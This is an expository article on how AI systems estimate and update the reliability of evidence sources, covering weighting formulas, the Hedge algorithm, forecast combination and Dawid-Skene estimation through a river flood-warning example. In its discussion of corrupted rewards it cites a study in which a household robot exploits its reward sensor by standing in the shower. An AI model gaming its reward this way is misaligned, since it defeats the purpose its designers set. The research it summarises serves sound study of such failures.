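# How AI systems estimate the reliability of their own evidence sources as they run

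## What it means to estimate the reliability of a source

AI systems that act in the world depend on outside information, such as sensor readings, documents, software tool results, statements from people, and answers from other models. Some of this information is wrong, and pieces of it often contradict each other, so the system needs a way to decide how much to trust each source. Its designers can rarely decide this in advance, because sensors drift with age and a website that was accurate last year may have changed hands since. Statisticians and control engineers have worked on this problem for a long time. The same problem now arises with text for language models that search the web and call tools.

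A hypothetical flood-warning system monitors a small river. At midnight, gauge A reads 30 decimetres and gauge B reads 35. According to a regional bulletin, the river is falling, but a warden upstream phones to report water coming over the bank. The system must give a single estimate of the water level and a confidence level for it. A duty officer will use both to decide whether to wake two hundred households.

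A *source* is anything that gives the system reports about the world, such as each gauge, the bulletin and the warden. A *report* is one item from a source, such as the reading of 35 or the phone call. The *reliability* of a source is how closely its reports match the truth. For claims that are simply right or wrong, this is the share that is right. For measurements, it is the size of the typical error, which engineers usually express as the *noise variance*, the average squared random error. The *weight* of a report is how much it influences the system's conclusion.

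Suppose a surveyor reads the level off a painted staff the next morning. That reading is an *outcome*, which is later information, independent of the source, that shows whether a report was right. *Online estimation* means revising the reliability estimate after each new report, without stopping to retrain on a fixed dataset. If 18 of the warden's 20 past calls were correct, the simplest estimate of his reliability is 90%. One false alarm lowers it to 18 out of 21, about 86%, and the system can use the new figure for his next call. *Calibration* is how closely stated reliability matches actual reliability. Of the reports that the system gives 80% confidence, 80% should turn out right. The same standard applies to the system's own conclusions.

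A single reliability figure does not show what kind of error a source makes. Waves slapping against a gauge scatter its readings randomly around the true level, and the system can reduce this error by averaging many readings. Averaging does not remove a constant bias, so if the installers set gauge B's zero mark wrongly and it reads 3 decimetres too high, the average of a thousand readings is also 3 decimetres too high. The system could still compare the readings with a few reliable outcomes, find the bias and subtract it. Deliberate deception is harder to deal with, because the deceiver chooses when to send a false report. Someone who wants to cause a needless evacuation can first send accurate reports for a year, which makes the system's record of that year a poor guide to the false report that follows.

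A source that is usually wrong can still be informative. In the experiment in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, people saw red and blue squares, each with the percentage chance that its source showed the correct colour. A source at 50% gives no information in this task, but a source well below 50% is useful if the listener knows the percentage and reverses the report.

### Weighting two sensors

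The cost of a wrong reliability estimate is easiest to see with the two gauges. Assume that neither has a bias and that their errors are independent. Write $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ for their noise variances, and let the system combine the readings $x_A$ and $x_B$ with weights that sum to 1:

$$\hat{x} = w\,x_A + (1-w)\,x_B .$$

The combined estimate is then right on average whatever the value of $w$. Its variance does depend on $w$:

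$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_B^2 .$$

Setting the derivative $2w\sigma_A^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_B^2$ to zero gives the best weight and the variance that goes with it:

$$w^* = \frac{1/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}, \qquad V(w^*) = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2} .$$

*Inverse-variance weighting* gives each reading a weight proportional to one divided by its noise variance. A tracking filter, which follows a moving object by blending a prediction with each new reading, repeats essentially this calculation at every step.

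If gauge A has a noise variance of 1 and gauge B has a noise variance of 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the combined level is 31 decimetres, and the combined variance is 0.8. This is lower than gauge A's variance of 1, so even a noisy second gauge helps if the system has an accurate estimate of that gauge's noise variance.

Suppose the system has the two variances swapped. It then gives gauge A a weight of 0.2 and gauge B a weight of 0.8, and estimates the level at 34 decimetres. The actual variance of this estimate is $0.04 \times 1 + 0.64 \times 4 = 2.6$. Equal weights, which require no reliability estimates, would have given a variance of 1.25, and gauge A alone would have given 1. Yet the system still reports a variance of 0.8, because swapping the two inputs doesn't change the result of the formula for the combined variance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the system's stated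 95% range contains the true level only about 72% of the time.

The two kinds of damage need not go together, as other mistaken assumptions about the same gauges show:

| Noise variances the system assumes (A, B) | Weight on A | Variance it states | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
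| 4 and 1 (swapped) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.60 |

The weights depend only on the ratio of the two variances, but the stated confidence also depends on their size. A system that assumes variances of 0.25 and 1, when the true variances are larger but in the same ratio, therefore gives the best possible answer but overstates its confidence by a wide margin. Small errors in the ratio add little variance to the answer, because the added variance grows with the square of the error in the weight.

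More evidence can also reduce the error caused by misjudging reliability. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) point out in *Knowledge through social networks* that beliefs still converge to the truth when the reasoner's estimate of evidence quality is noticeably wrong. This requires that the reasoner is right about whether each piece of evidence counts for or against the claim, and that the pieces are independent. Similarly, if the river holds steady, a system with the gauges' weights swapped will eventually estimate the right level, but it needs 3.25 times as many readings as a system with correct weights to get equally close.

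The independence condition fails more easily. Errors that several sources share are called *correlated errors*. Suppose passing barges send the same wave past both gauges, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 now give an actual variance of 1.12, but the system still reports a variance of 0.8. The best weight for gauge B is now zero.

### Claims and language models

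The warden's call is a claim, which can't be averaged, so the system uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies its odds that the bank is overflowing by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance that the warden would make this call if the bank were overflowing divided by the chance that he would make it if the bank were dry. Suppose the system starts with a 10% probability that the bank is overflowing. If the warden calls in 80% of real floods and on 10% of dry nights, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 47%. If he calls on 40% of dry nights instead, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to only 18%. The same call leads to different results because the system assumes a different false-alarm rate for the warden.

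Many systems that now receive such claims are language models. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, which it processes as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a separate search program selects passages and adds them to the model's input beside the question. When the model calls a tool, the application adds the tool's response to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes.

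A model receives an official bulletin and a forged one as text in the same input. Unlike the two-gauge formula, this arrangement has no separate number for the noise of each source. To learn how much weight a model gives a document, researchers usually have to change the document and measure how much the answer changes.

### Where an estimate can come from

So far we have taken the noise variances as given, but a running system has to estimate them. It can use four kinds of information: outcomes, agreement among sources, fit with its existing beliefs, and descriptions of the source.

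The most direct way to estimate a source's reliability is to compare its reports with outcomes. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a new pregnancy test. The makers try it on many women and compare each result with what later turns out to be the case, which gives them the two rates that Bayes' rule requires. A system can keep such a record while it runs. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a design in which user feedback raises the score of a data source that contributed to a correct answer and lowers the score of one that contributed to an error. Because the language model sometimes answered without using the documents, the system keeps a separate score for usefulness, and an answer with no basis in the documents does not change the reliability score. The quality of such a record depends on the users,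 because their feedback reflects the outcome only if they know the right answer.

Often a system never learns the outcome that would show whether its sources were right. Hahn and colleagues mention a trial witness, whom the court hears once, about an event that happened once. In this position, a system can check whether its sources agree with each other, which is *agreement-based estimation*. Agreement is informative, but it can't always show which source is more reliable. If the system records the differences between the two gauges over many nights, their average square will settle near 5, the sum of the two noise variances. The sum would be the same if the variances were swapped, so the system needs further information, such as a third gauge, to tell which variance belongs to which gauge. Copying is a worse problem, because two websites that repeat the same bulletin agree perfectly even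 on the nights when the bulletin is wrong.

With only one source, a system can still judge a report by whether it fits what the system already believes, which is called *belief-based updating*. Under this approach, someone who hears from a stranger that the Earth is flat should consider the claim very slightly more probable and the stranger less reliable than before. Hahn and colleagues note that some philosophers regard the procedure as rational and that experiments have found people using it. However, a system that wrongly believes the river is falling will rate the warden as less reliable after a correct report. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared belief-based with outcome-based strategies in simulations and identified conditions in which no strategy for judging the evidence helps.

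Finally, a system can go by a description of the source: its name, its type, its style or what others say about it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) draws on research on human judgement to distinguish between *presumed* credibility, which comes from general assumptions about, say, newspapers or social media, and *reputed* credibility, which comes from third-party reports. A designer can write presumptions directly into a program. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ranks health documents by multiplying their similarity to the question by a fixed factor for the type of source. The factor is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The paper says these numbers are assumptions and were not learned from data. They also stay the same however often a given blog turns out to be right, so they can serve as a starting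 point for online estimation but cannot replace it.

A score between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for an estimate of reliability. *DataRecycle* (2026) computes a trust score for web documents from their citations, information density and neutrality of style, but warns that the score is not a calibrated probability that a claim is correct. A dishonest author can also imitate style and citations. Features like these are useful when somebody has checked them against outcomes. Hahn and colleagues give the example of speech patterns that past observation has linked to lying, which a listener can use to judge a witness who has no track record.

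### Three questions about the result

Whichever information a system uses, there are three things to check: whether the reliability estimate matches the source's actual errors, whether the system gives each report the weight that the estimate implies, and whether its confidence in the final answer is right. In the two-gauge formula, the estimate determines the weights, but nothing guarantees this in a language model. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found that some models rated a source and then only partly followed their own rating.

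Researchers can test how a model uses a reliability estimate, separately from how it forms one, by giving it the reliability figure. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports such a test of two models, Gemma and Qwen, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt named the option that an independent predictor had chosen and stated how often the predictor was correct. A predictor that is correct 25% of the time is no better than a blind guess, so its choice should not affect the model's answer. If the predictor is never correct, the named option must be wrong. Both models nevertheless moved substantially towards the named option in both conditions.

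A system can estimate the reliability of its sources and weight them correctly, yet still state the wrong confidence. With the gauges beside the barges, the system has both noise variances right and weights the readings accordingly, but its stated variance is too low because it does not account for the shared wave. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the *expected calibration error* of language models. The method sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Across four small open models with ordinary retrieval, the average error exceeded 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

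The same researchers then gave two of these models a passage supporting the correct answer and added two passages supporting a wrong answer. Calibration worsened markedly, but the models' average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. When the two added passages were instead unrelated to the question, average confidence rose. These models have about 8 billion parameters, so they are a weak guide to how the largest current systems would behave.

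## Mathematical results when the truth is later revealed

If the system learns the truth after every report, it can count how often each source was right and weight the sources accordingly. Statisticians know the best way to set the weights when the sources err independently and their reliability stays constant. The mathematical guarantees are weaker for sources that deceive or whose reliability changes.

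### From a track record to a weight

Suppose several sources answer the same yes/no question, such as whether the river has topped its bank. Let $p$ be the chance that a source is right, and assume that it is as good at recognising a flood as a dry night. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of $p/(1-p)$. If the sources err independently, the system multiplies their ratios. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each source in effect casts a vote with weight

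$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the system chooses the answer with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often, provided that the errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard only independence as a serious restriction, because a system can easily estimate from data how often each answer is true. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the same formula for experts whose competence a system learns as it runs. A source at 50% gets a weight of zero, and a source below 50% gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote.

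A source with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 2.20, and a source with $p = 0.7$ has a weight of 0.85. If the first source says the bank is dry and two sources of the second kind say it is overflowing, the total is 2.20 against 1.69, so the system accepts the first source's report, but should do so with only 62% confidence. The two weaker sources can never outweigh the first, so the system is right 90% of the time. With equal weights, it would be right 87% of the time. A third independent source with $p = 0.7$ that also said the bank was overflowing would raise the opposing total to 2.54 and reverse the decision. If the two weaker sources copy each other, their combined weight should be only 0.85.

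The system's only evidence that $p$ is 0.9 may be that the source was right 9 times out of 10, and a less reliable source could easily have the same record. Berend and Kontorovich handle this with a *prior*, a probability distribution over $p$ that the system assumes before the first report. A uniform prior treats every value of $p$ as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary correct report and one imaginary wrong one. The estimate becomes 10 out of 12, or 0.83, and the weight becomes $\log(10/2) = 1.61$. The two sources at 0.7 now win with a combined weight of 1.69, provided that their figures come from long records. If each has been right only 7 times out of 10, their weights fall to 0.69 each and the first source wins again.

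More generally, if a source was right $k$ times out of $m$ and the prior is worth $\alpha$ correct reports and $\beta$ wrong ones, the best weight is

$$\hat{w} = \log\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}.$$

A designer who knows that sources of this type are usually right about 60% of the time might start with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 4$. The record of 9 out of 10 then gives a log-odds weight of only 1.10. The prior therefore matters a great deal for a new source but hardly at all for one with a thousand recorded outcomes.

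Putting the raw proportion into the log-odds formula works badly on short records. A source that has been right three times out of three gets an infinite weight and overrides all the others, whereas the uniform prior gives it a weight of 1.39. Berend and Kontorovich simulated committees of five sources, with reliabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and compared the raw log-odds with a cruder weight, the observed proportion minus one half. The raw log-odds did better than the cruder weight only after about 60 outcomes per source. The weights with a prior did better than both throughout, as expected, because the simulation drew the reliabilities from that same prior. Berend and Kontorovich could not work out in advance how often this best rule would be wrong and left that as an open problem.

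### When reliability changes

All these formulas treat $p$ as fixed. Suppose a sensor is right 90% of the time for 1,000 reports, then breaks and does no better than a coin flip. A system that counts every report equally will take a long time to detect the change, because the 1,000 old reports outnumber the new ones.

The system can instead keep only the most recent reports, or discount old ones by multiplying both of its counts by a factor such as 0.98 before adding each new report. The table gives the average estimate at various times after the break. Its second column gives the standard deviation of the estimate just before the break, when the true figure was 0.90.

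| Method | Random error before the break | 50 reports after | 200 reports after | 1,000 reports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Last 200 reports | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discount of 2% per report | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Last 20 reports | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the full count, the broken sensor still has a weight of 0.85 after a thousand useless reports. The window of 20 reacts fastest, but it misjudges healthy sensors. A sensor that is right 90% of the time will show no errors in its last 20 reports about one time in eight. About as often, it will show four or more errors, which cuts its raw weight from 2.20 to 1.39 or less. The best length of memory depends on how often sensors break, which the system also has to estimate or guess.

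A source that builds trust in order to deceive is a harder problem than a broken sensor, because it reports accurately until the report that matters. With a uniform prior, a source that has been right on 365 days out of 365 has a weight of 5.90. Its first lie then outvotes six independent sources with reliability 0.7 and lowers its weight only to 5.21. Using only the last 20 reports limits the weight to 3.04, but past lies also drop out of the record quickly, so a source that lies in every twenty-first report would have a perfect recent record before each lie.

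The system could count errors in proportion to the damage they do, so that one false evacuation report cancels hundreds of correct routine reports. That would lower the source's weight after its first lie but would not prevent the lie, because no method based only on a source's record can tell an honest source from one that will lie but has not yet done so. Limiting the weight of any single source reduces the damage. With a limit of 2.20, three independent sources with reliability 0.7 can together overrule the liar. However, the system will also overrule an excellent honest source more often than it should.

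### The Hedge algorithm

Some guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses when each source is wrong. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe a branch of learning theory that makes no assumptions about how the data arise, and instead judges a forecaster by its accumulated loss. Its best-known method is *Hedge*, also called exponential weights or multiplicative weights. For $N$ sources it works as follows:

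1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. In each round, divide the weights by their sum to get shares. Use the shares to average the reports or, if the reports cannot be averaged, to pick one source at random, as in the version in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019).
3. When the outcome arrives, give each source a loss $\ell$ between 0 for a correct report and 1 for a completely wrong one.
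4. Multiply each source's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$ and go on to the next round.

The number $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets how sharply the system reacts to an error. Take the system's own loss in a round to be the average of the sources' losses, weighted by their shares. Its *regret* after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the source that turned out best. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give the standard result that with $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$,

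$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For 10 sources and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 34, or 3.4% of the rounds. The learning rate is then 0.136, so each complete error reduces a source's weight by about 13%.

The proof follows the sum of the weights. Write $H$ for the system's total loss and $L^*$ for the best source's. The sum starts at $N$ and ends no lower than $e^{-\eta L^*}$, since the best source alone has that much weight left. Whenever the system suffers a loss $h$, the sources with large shares have done badly, so the sum shrinks. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that each round multiplies the sum by at most $e^{-\eta h + \eta^2/8}$. Combining the two facts and taking logarithms gives

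$$H - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large because the system is slow to abandon bad sources, and a large $\eta$ makes the second term large because the system overreacts. The recommended value makes the two terms equal, at about 17 each in the example. If the system does not know $T$ in advance, it can lower $\eta$ as it runs. *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) cites a bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ plus a smaller term for this approach. The main term is about 68 in the example, twice the earlier bound.

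A simpler strategy is to always trust the source with the best record so far, but it can fail completely even with only two sources. De Rooij and colleagues describe a sequence in which the two sources alternate errors so that the current leader is always wrong in the next round. Over 1,000 rounds, the simple strategy has a regret of about 500, while the bound for Hedge is about 19. On ordinary data, where one source is steadily better, the simple strategy often does better than Hedge. The researchers therefore built FlipFlop, an algorithm that alternates between the simple strategy and a version of Hedge. Its regret stays within a constant factor of the better of the two guarantees.

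Hedge is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single source, which can be a low standard. A majority vote of ten independent sources, each right 70% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time, but the guarantee allows Hedge to be wrong in roughly a third of the rounds. The best single source is also a poor standard if the sources' reliability changes. If one source is right for 500 rounds and then wrong for the next 500, and another does the reverse, each has a total loss of 500. Hedge also loses about 500, although a system that switched at the right moment would lose almost nothing.

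Discounting old losses helps with such changes. *A new Hedging algorithm and its application to inferring latent random variables* (2008) gives regret bounds for discounted losses, where the discount rate determines how many rounds effectively count. A shorter memory weakens the guarantee per round, which is the same trade-off as with the sensor that broke.

Hedge's weights are not estimates of reliability. They depend only on each source's total loss and the learning rate. After 1,000 rounds in the example, a source with 300 errors has about a trillionth of the weight of a source with 100 errors, although it is still right 70% of the time. A pair of sources with 400 errors each splits the weight the same way as a pair with 100 errors each. A system that needs calibrated reliabilities has to keep the plain counts as well. The bound also counts every round equally, so the 34 extra losses it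 allows could include the one night when the river floods.

### When equal weights do better

Estimated weights can perform worse than equal weights. Economists who combine forecasts of quantities such as output have repeatedly found that a simple average beats more elaborate combinations. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts. In their comparison, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best weighting schemes often made little or no use of the forecasters' past performance.

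Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to error in the estimated weights and supported this with a small simulation and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, supplied a general theory. The usual proof that optimal weights are best treats the weights as fixed, but in practice they are estimated from data, which usually adds variance to the combined forecast. If the errors in the weights are correlated with the forecasts, the combination can be biased even when every forecast is unbiased.

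The two river gauges show when estimation pays. With unbiased gauges and independent errors, using a weight $w$ instead of the best weight $w^*$ adds $(w - w^*)^2(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)$ to the variance. Equal weights miss $w^*$ by a fixed amount, while estimated weights miss it by a random amount. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the current readings, it beats equal weights only when

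$$\text{standard deviation of } \hat{w} < \left|w^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

If two gauges have noise variances of 1 and 4, the best weight on gauge A is 0.8, and a handful of outcomes is enough for estimated weights to beat equal weights. If the variances are 1 and 1.5, the best weight is 0.6 and the system needs roughly 23 outcomes, assuming normally distributed errors. With variances of 1 and 1.2, it needs about 120. Estimating the weights is hardest when the gauges are nearly equally reliable, which is also when it improves accuracy least.

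Claeskens and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a million runs that combined two forecasts of a time series, estimating the weight from 30 observations. Compared with equal weights, fully estimated weights gave a variance about 3–4% higher when the best weight was near one half and up to about 15% lower when it was far from one half. The losses nearly disappeared when the researchers ignored the correlation between the forecasts' errors and estimated only the two variances, a method Smith and Wallis also recommend. For the gauges beside the barges, this method gives the same variance of 1.12 as before, compared with 1.00 for the best weights and 1.75 for equal weights.

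The puzzle may also have other causes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* mentions breaks in the economy, after which weights learned from older data no longer fit. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the usual statistical tests can hardly detect differences between sets of weights, because variation in the forecasting models obscures them. A study that finds no benefit from estimated weights may therefore have missed a real one.

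Economic forecasts are also an unfavourable case for estimating weights, because professional forecasters with similar data tend to be about equally good. A system that reads both a hospital database and an anonymous forum has much more to gain from estimating how reliable each one is. If its record is short, it can use a weight partway between the estimate and one half. When estimated and equal weights do equally well, the weight halfway between them adds only half as much variance as either. A prior that assumes the sources are similar has much the same effect.

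### Missing and corrupted outcomes

Hedge needs an outcome for every source in every round, including sources the system did not use. But often the system only learns how good a report was if it requested that report. Suppose it has one source with a long record of 0.7 reliability and then gains access to a new one whose true reliability is 0.9. With a uniform prior, it rates the new source at 0.5. If it always consults the source with the higher rating, it never tries the new one and so never learns that it is better. A retrieval system that updates scores only for the sources it retrieves can keep missing a better source for the same reason.

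The usual remedy is to consult every source some of the time, at random, and to adjust the recorded losses for how often each source is consulted. If the system consults a source with probability $q$, it divides the observed loss by $q$, and it records zero in rounds when it does not consult that source. The recorded loss is then right on average, but very noisy when $q$ is small. Applying this correction to a regret bound in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) gives an expected regret of at most $2\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, which is about 303 for 10 sources and 1,000 rounds. The same bound gives about 96 when the system sees every loss, so seeing only one source per round multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{N}$.

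Outcomes can also be missing for only one kind of error. If the duty officer sends a surveyor out only after an alarm, the system can count the warden's false alarms but not the floods he failed to report. It will then lack one of the two rates that Bayes' rule requires, however many outcomes it collects.

The outcome signal itself may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in systems that learn to act by seeking high reward. In the paper's model, each situation has a true reward, but the system sees only an observed reward, which is wrong in some situations. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

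Their first result is an impossibility theorem. If any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst strategy's. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the robot observes the same rewards. Because the robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, it behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Even if it suspects that the shower's reward is false, it has no better reason to trust the reward for baking a cake.

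Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by limiting how many situations can be corrupt. Even so, a Bayesian system that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can do almost as badly as possible. In their example, at most two situations are corrupt. With 100 situations that might be corrupt, the system's regret per step approaches 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. This happens because the system learns a situation's reward only while it is in that situation, so it never gets evidence against a high reward it observes in a corrupt one.

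The proposed remedy is to let the system learn about each situation from elsewhere, for instance from a human supervisor's evaluation. If at most $q$ situations are corrupt, the system can learn the true reward of a situation when it can observe that reward either from one situation known to be safe or from more than $2q$ situations. In the second case, at most $q$ observations are wrong, so the majority is right. Similarly, the flood system could check gauge B against a staff reading known to be sound. If it had three separate checks, and at most one was corrupt, it could take the majority.

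This remedy requires every uncorrupted observation to be exactly right. The limit $q$ must also come from outside the system, because the observations can't show how many of them are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues consider such a limit plausible for faulty sensors but think other problems, such as a supervisor who misjudges situations, probably need different assumptions. Without any limit, a system cannot tell checks that are all correct from checks that are all wrong in a consistent way.

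## Mathematical results when the truth is never revealed

If no surveyor ever checks the river, the flood-warning system can only compare its sources with each other. With two gauges, the average squared difference between readings gave only the sum of their noise variances. A third gauge lets the system find each variance, if the gauges are unbiased and err independently. Suppose gauge C has a noise variance of 2. The average squared differences are then 5 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. Adding the two that involve gauge A and subtracting the third gives 2, which is twice gauge A's variance.

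### Three sources that err independently

Yes/no reports work similarly, with products in place of sums. Suppose three volunteers, Ana, Ben and Cal, report every night whether the river is over its bank. Assume that their errors are independent given the truth, and that each volunteer is as likely to err on a flood night as on a dry one. If a flood report counts as +1 and a dry report as −1, the product of two volunteers' reports is +1 when both are right or both are wrong, and −1 when exactly one is wrong, whatever the truth is.

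Now score each volunteer +1 for a correct report and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who is right with probability $p$ has an average score of $a = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a coin flip. Because the errors are independent, the average product of two volunteers' reports equals the product of their $a$ values. Writing $c_{12}$ for the average product of Ana's and Ben's reports, and so on,

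$$c_{12} = a_1a_2, \qquad c_{13} = a_1a_3, \qquad c_{23} = a_2a_3 .$$

The system can observe all three averages. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only Ana's value:

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}} .$$

If Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%, their $a$ values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so Ana and Ben agree on 74% of nights, Ana and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. A system that knows only these three agreement rates can recover the average products and, from them, each person's accuracy. For Ana, $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, whose square root is 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cal.

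With this method, the system needs about seven times as many nights to estimate Ana's reliability as precisely as it could by learning the truth each morning and counting outcomes. For Cal, it needs only about 1.6 times as many.

The square root also has a negative solution. If Ana, Ben and Cal were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree exactly as often as before, because two people who are usually wrong about a yes/no question usually agree. The system therefore has to assume that most of its sources do better than chance. Under that assumption, it can still detect a single source that is usually wrong, because that source will tend to disagree with the others.

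### What copying does to the equations

Suppose Cal stops going to the river and repeats whatever Ben reports. Ben and Cal now agree every night, so $c_{23} = 1$, and Ana agrees with each of them on 74% of nights. The equations give

$$a_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.48} = 0.48, \qquad a_2 = a_3 = 1 .$$

According to this result, Ben and Cal are right 100% of the time and Ana, the best source, is right only 74% of the time. With log-odds weights, the system would follow Ben every night with complete confidence and be wrong on one night in five. The central weakness of agreement-based estimation is that its strongest protection against this is the assumption that it doesn't happen.

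A designer would probably become suspicious if Ben and Cal agreed every night, but occasional copying is harder to notice. If Cal copies Ben on a random half of the nights, the equations give 78% for Ana, 93% for Ben and 86% for Cal. These figures are all plausible, but the true ones are 90%, 80% and 75%. Cal needs to copy only about 13% of Ben's reports for the equations to rank Ben above Ana.

### The Dawid–Skene model

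A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method for larger problems in a 1979 paper in which the sources were doctors. Their model allows any number of sources and possible answers. It gives each source a table of error rates, which lists how often the source makes each possible report for each true answer. For yes/no questions, two numbers determine the whole table: *sensitivity*, the share of true yeses that the source reports as yes, and *specificity*, the share of true noes that it reports as no. The model still assumes that errors are independent given the truth.

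If the system knew the answers, it could count the error rates, and if it knew the error rates, it could work out the probable answers with Bayes' rule. It knows neither, so it alternates between the two calculations. This procedure is called *expectation-maximisation*, or EM:

1. Start with a rough probability for each possible answer to each question, such as the share of sources that gave it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional outcomes. If a flood on some night has a probability of 0.7, count the night as 0.7 of a flood night and 0.3 of a dry one. Estimate each source's error rates from these counts, along with how common each answer is.
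3. Use the new error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The three volunteers show why repetition helps. Suppose the system starts by treating the majority as certainly right, and marks a volunteer wrong whenever the other two disagree with them. Over many nights this gives 89% for Ana, 85% for Ben and 77% for Cal. Ben and Cal come out too high because the majority is itself wrong on about one night in ten. When Ana alone reports a dry bank, these figures imply only a 70% chance of a flood, so Ben and Cal get 0.7 of a correct report each and Ana gets 0.3. Recounting in this way gives 88%, 82% and 72%. Three further rounds give 88%, 81% and 70%, and the estimates then creep towards the true values. (This example uses a simplified version of the model, with equal error rates for both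 answers and floods on half the nights.)

Each round of EM makes the observed reports at least as probable under the model as before. However, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that EM is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, where no small change to the estimated error rates improves the fit but a quite different set might fit better. The result can therefore depend on the starting guess.

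### Faster solutions for yes/no reports

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is rare. If floods are rare, two volunteers who report a dry bank every night without looking will agree perfectly and nearly always be right. Jaffe and colleagues therefore use the covariance of two sources' reports, which is the average product minus the product of the averages. For the two volunteers who never look, it is zero. For sources $i$ and $j$ with independent errors, it is

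$$r_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1),$$

where $\pi$ is a source's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, and $b$ is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers. If both answers are equally common and each source errs equally on both, these are the same three-source equations as before. With more sources, the system has more equations than unknowns and looks for the values that fit them best. It can estimate $b$ from how three sources' reports vary together, and the typical error then shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

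One test of the method used ten classifiers, programs that each sorted 19,000 telescope recordings into gamma rays and background. Using the estimated error rates to combine the classifiers' answers improved balanced accuracy by about 2% on average over an earlier method of the same kind, and the improvement appeared in all 30 repetitions. Both methods clearly beat a majority vote. The classifiers are now old, but the result is still useful because their errors were not exactly independent.

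EM rereads all the stored reports in every round, which is inconvenient for a system that has to update as it runs. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) describes a method that needs only eight counters for three yes/no sources, one for each possible combination of reports. After each question, the system adds one to the matching counter. Because the eight proportions sum to one, only seven are free to vary, which matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each source and how often the correct answer is yes. An exact formula gives two solutions, the true one and its mirror image. A system could also give older counts less weight, as in the example of the sensor that broke.

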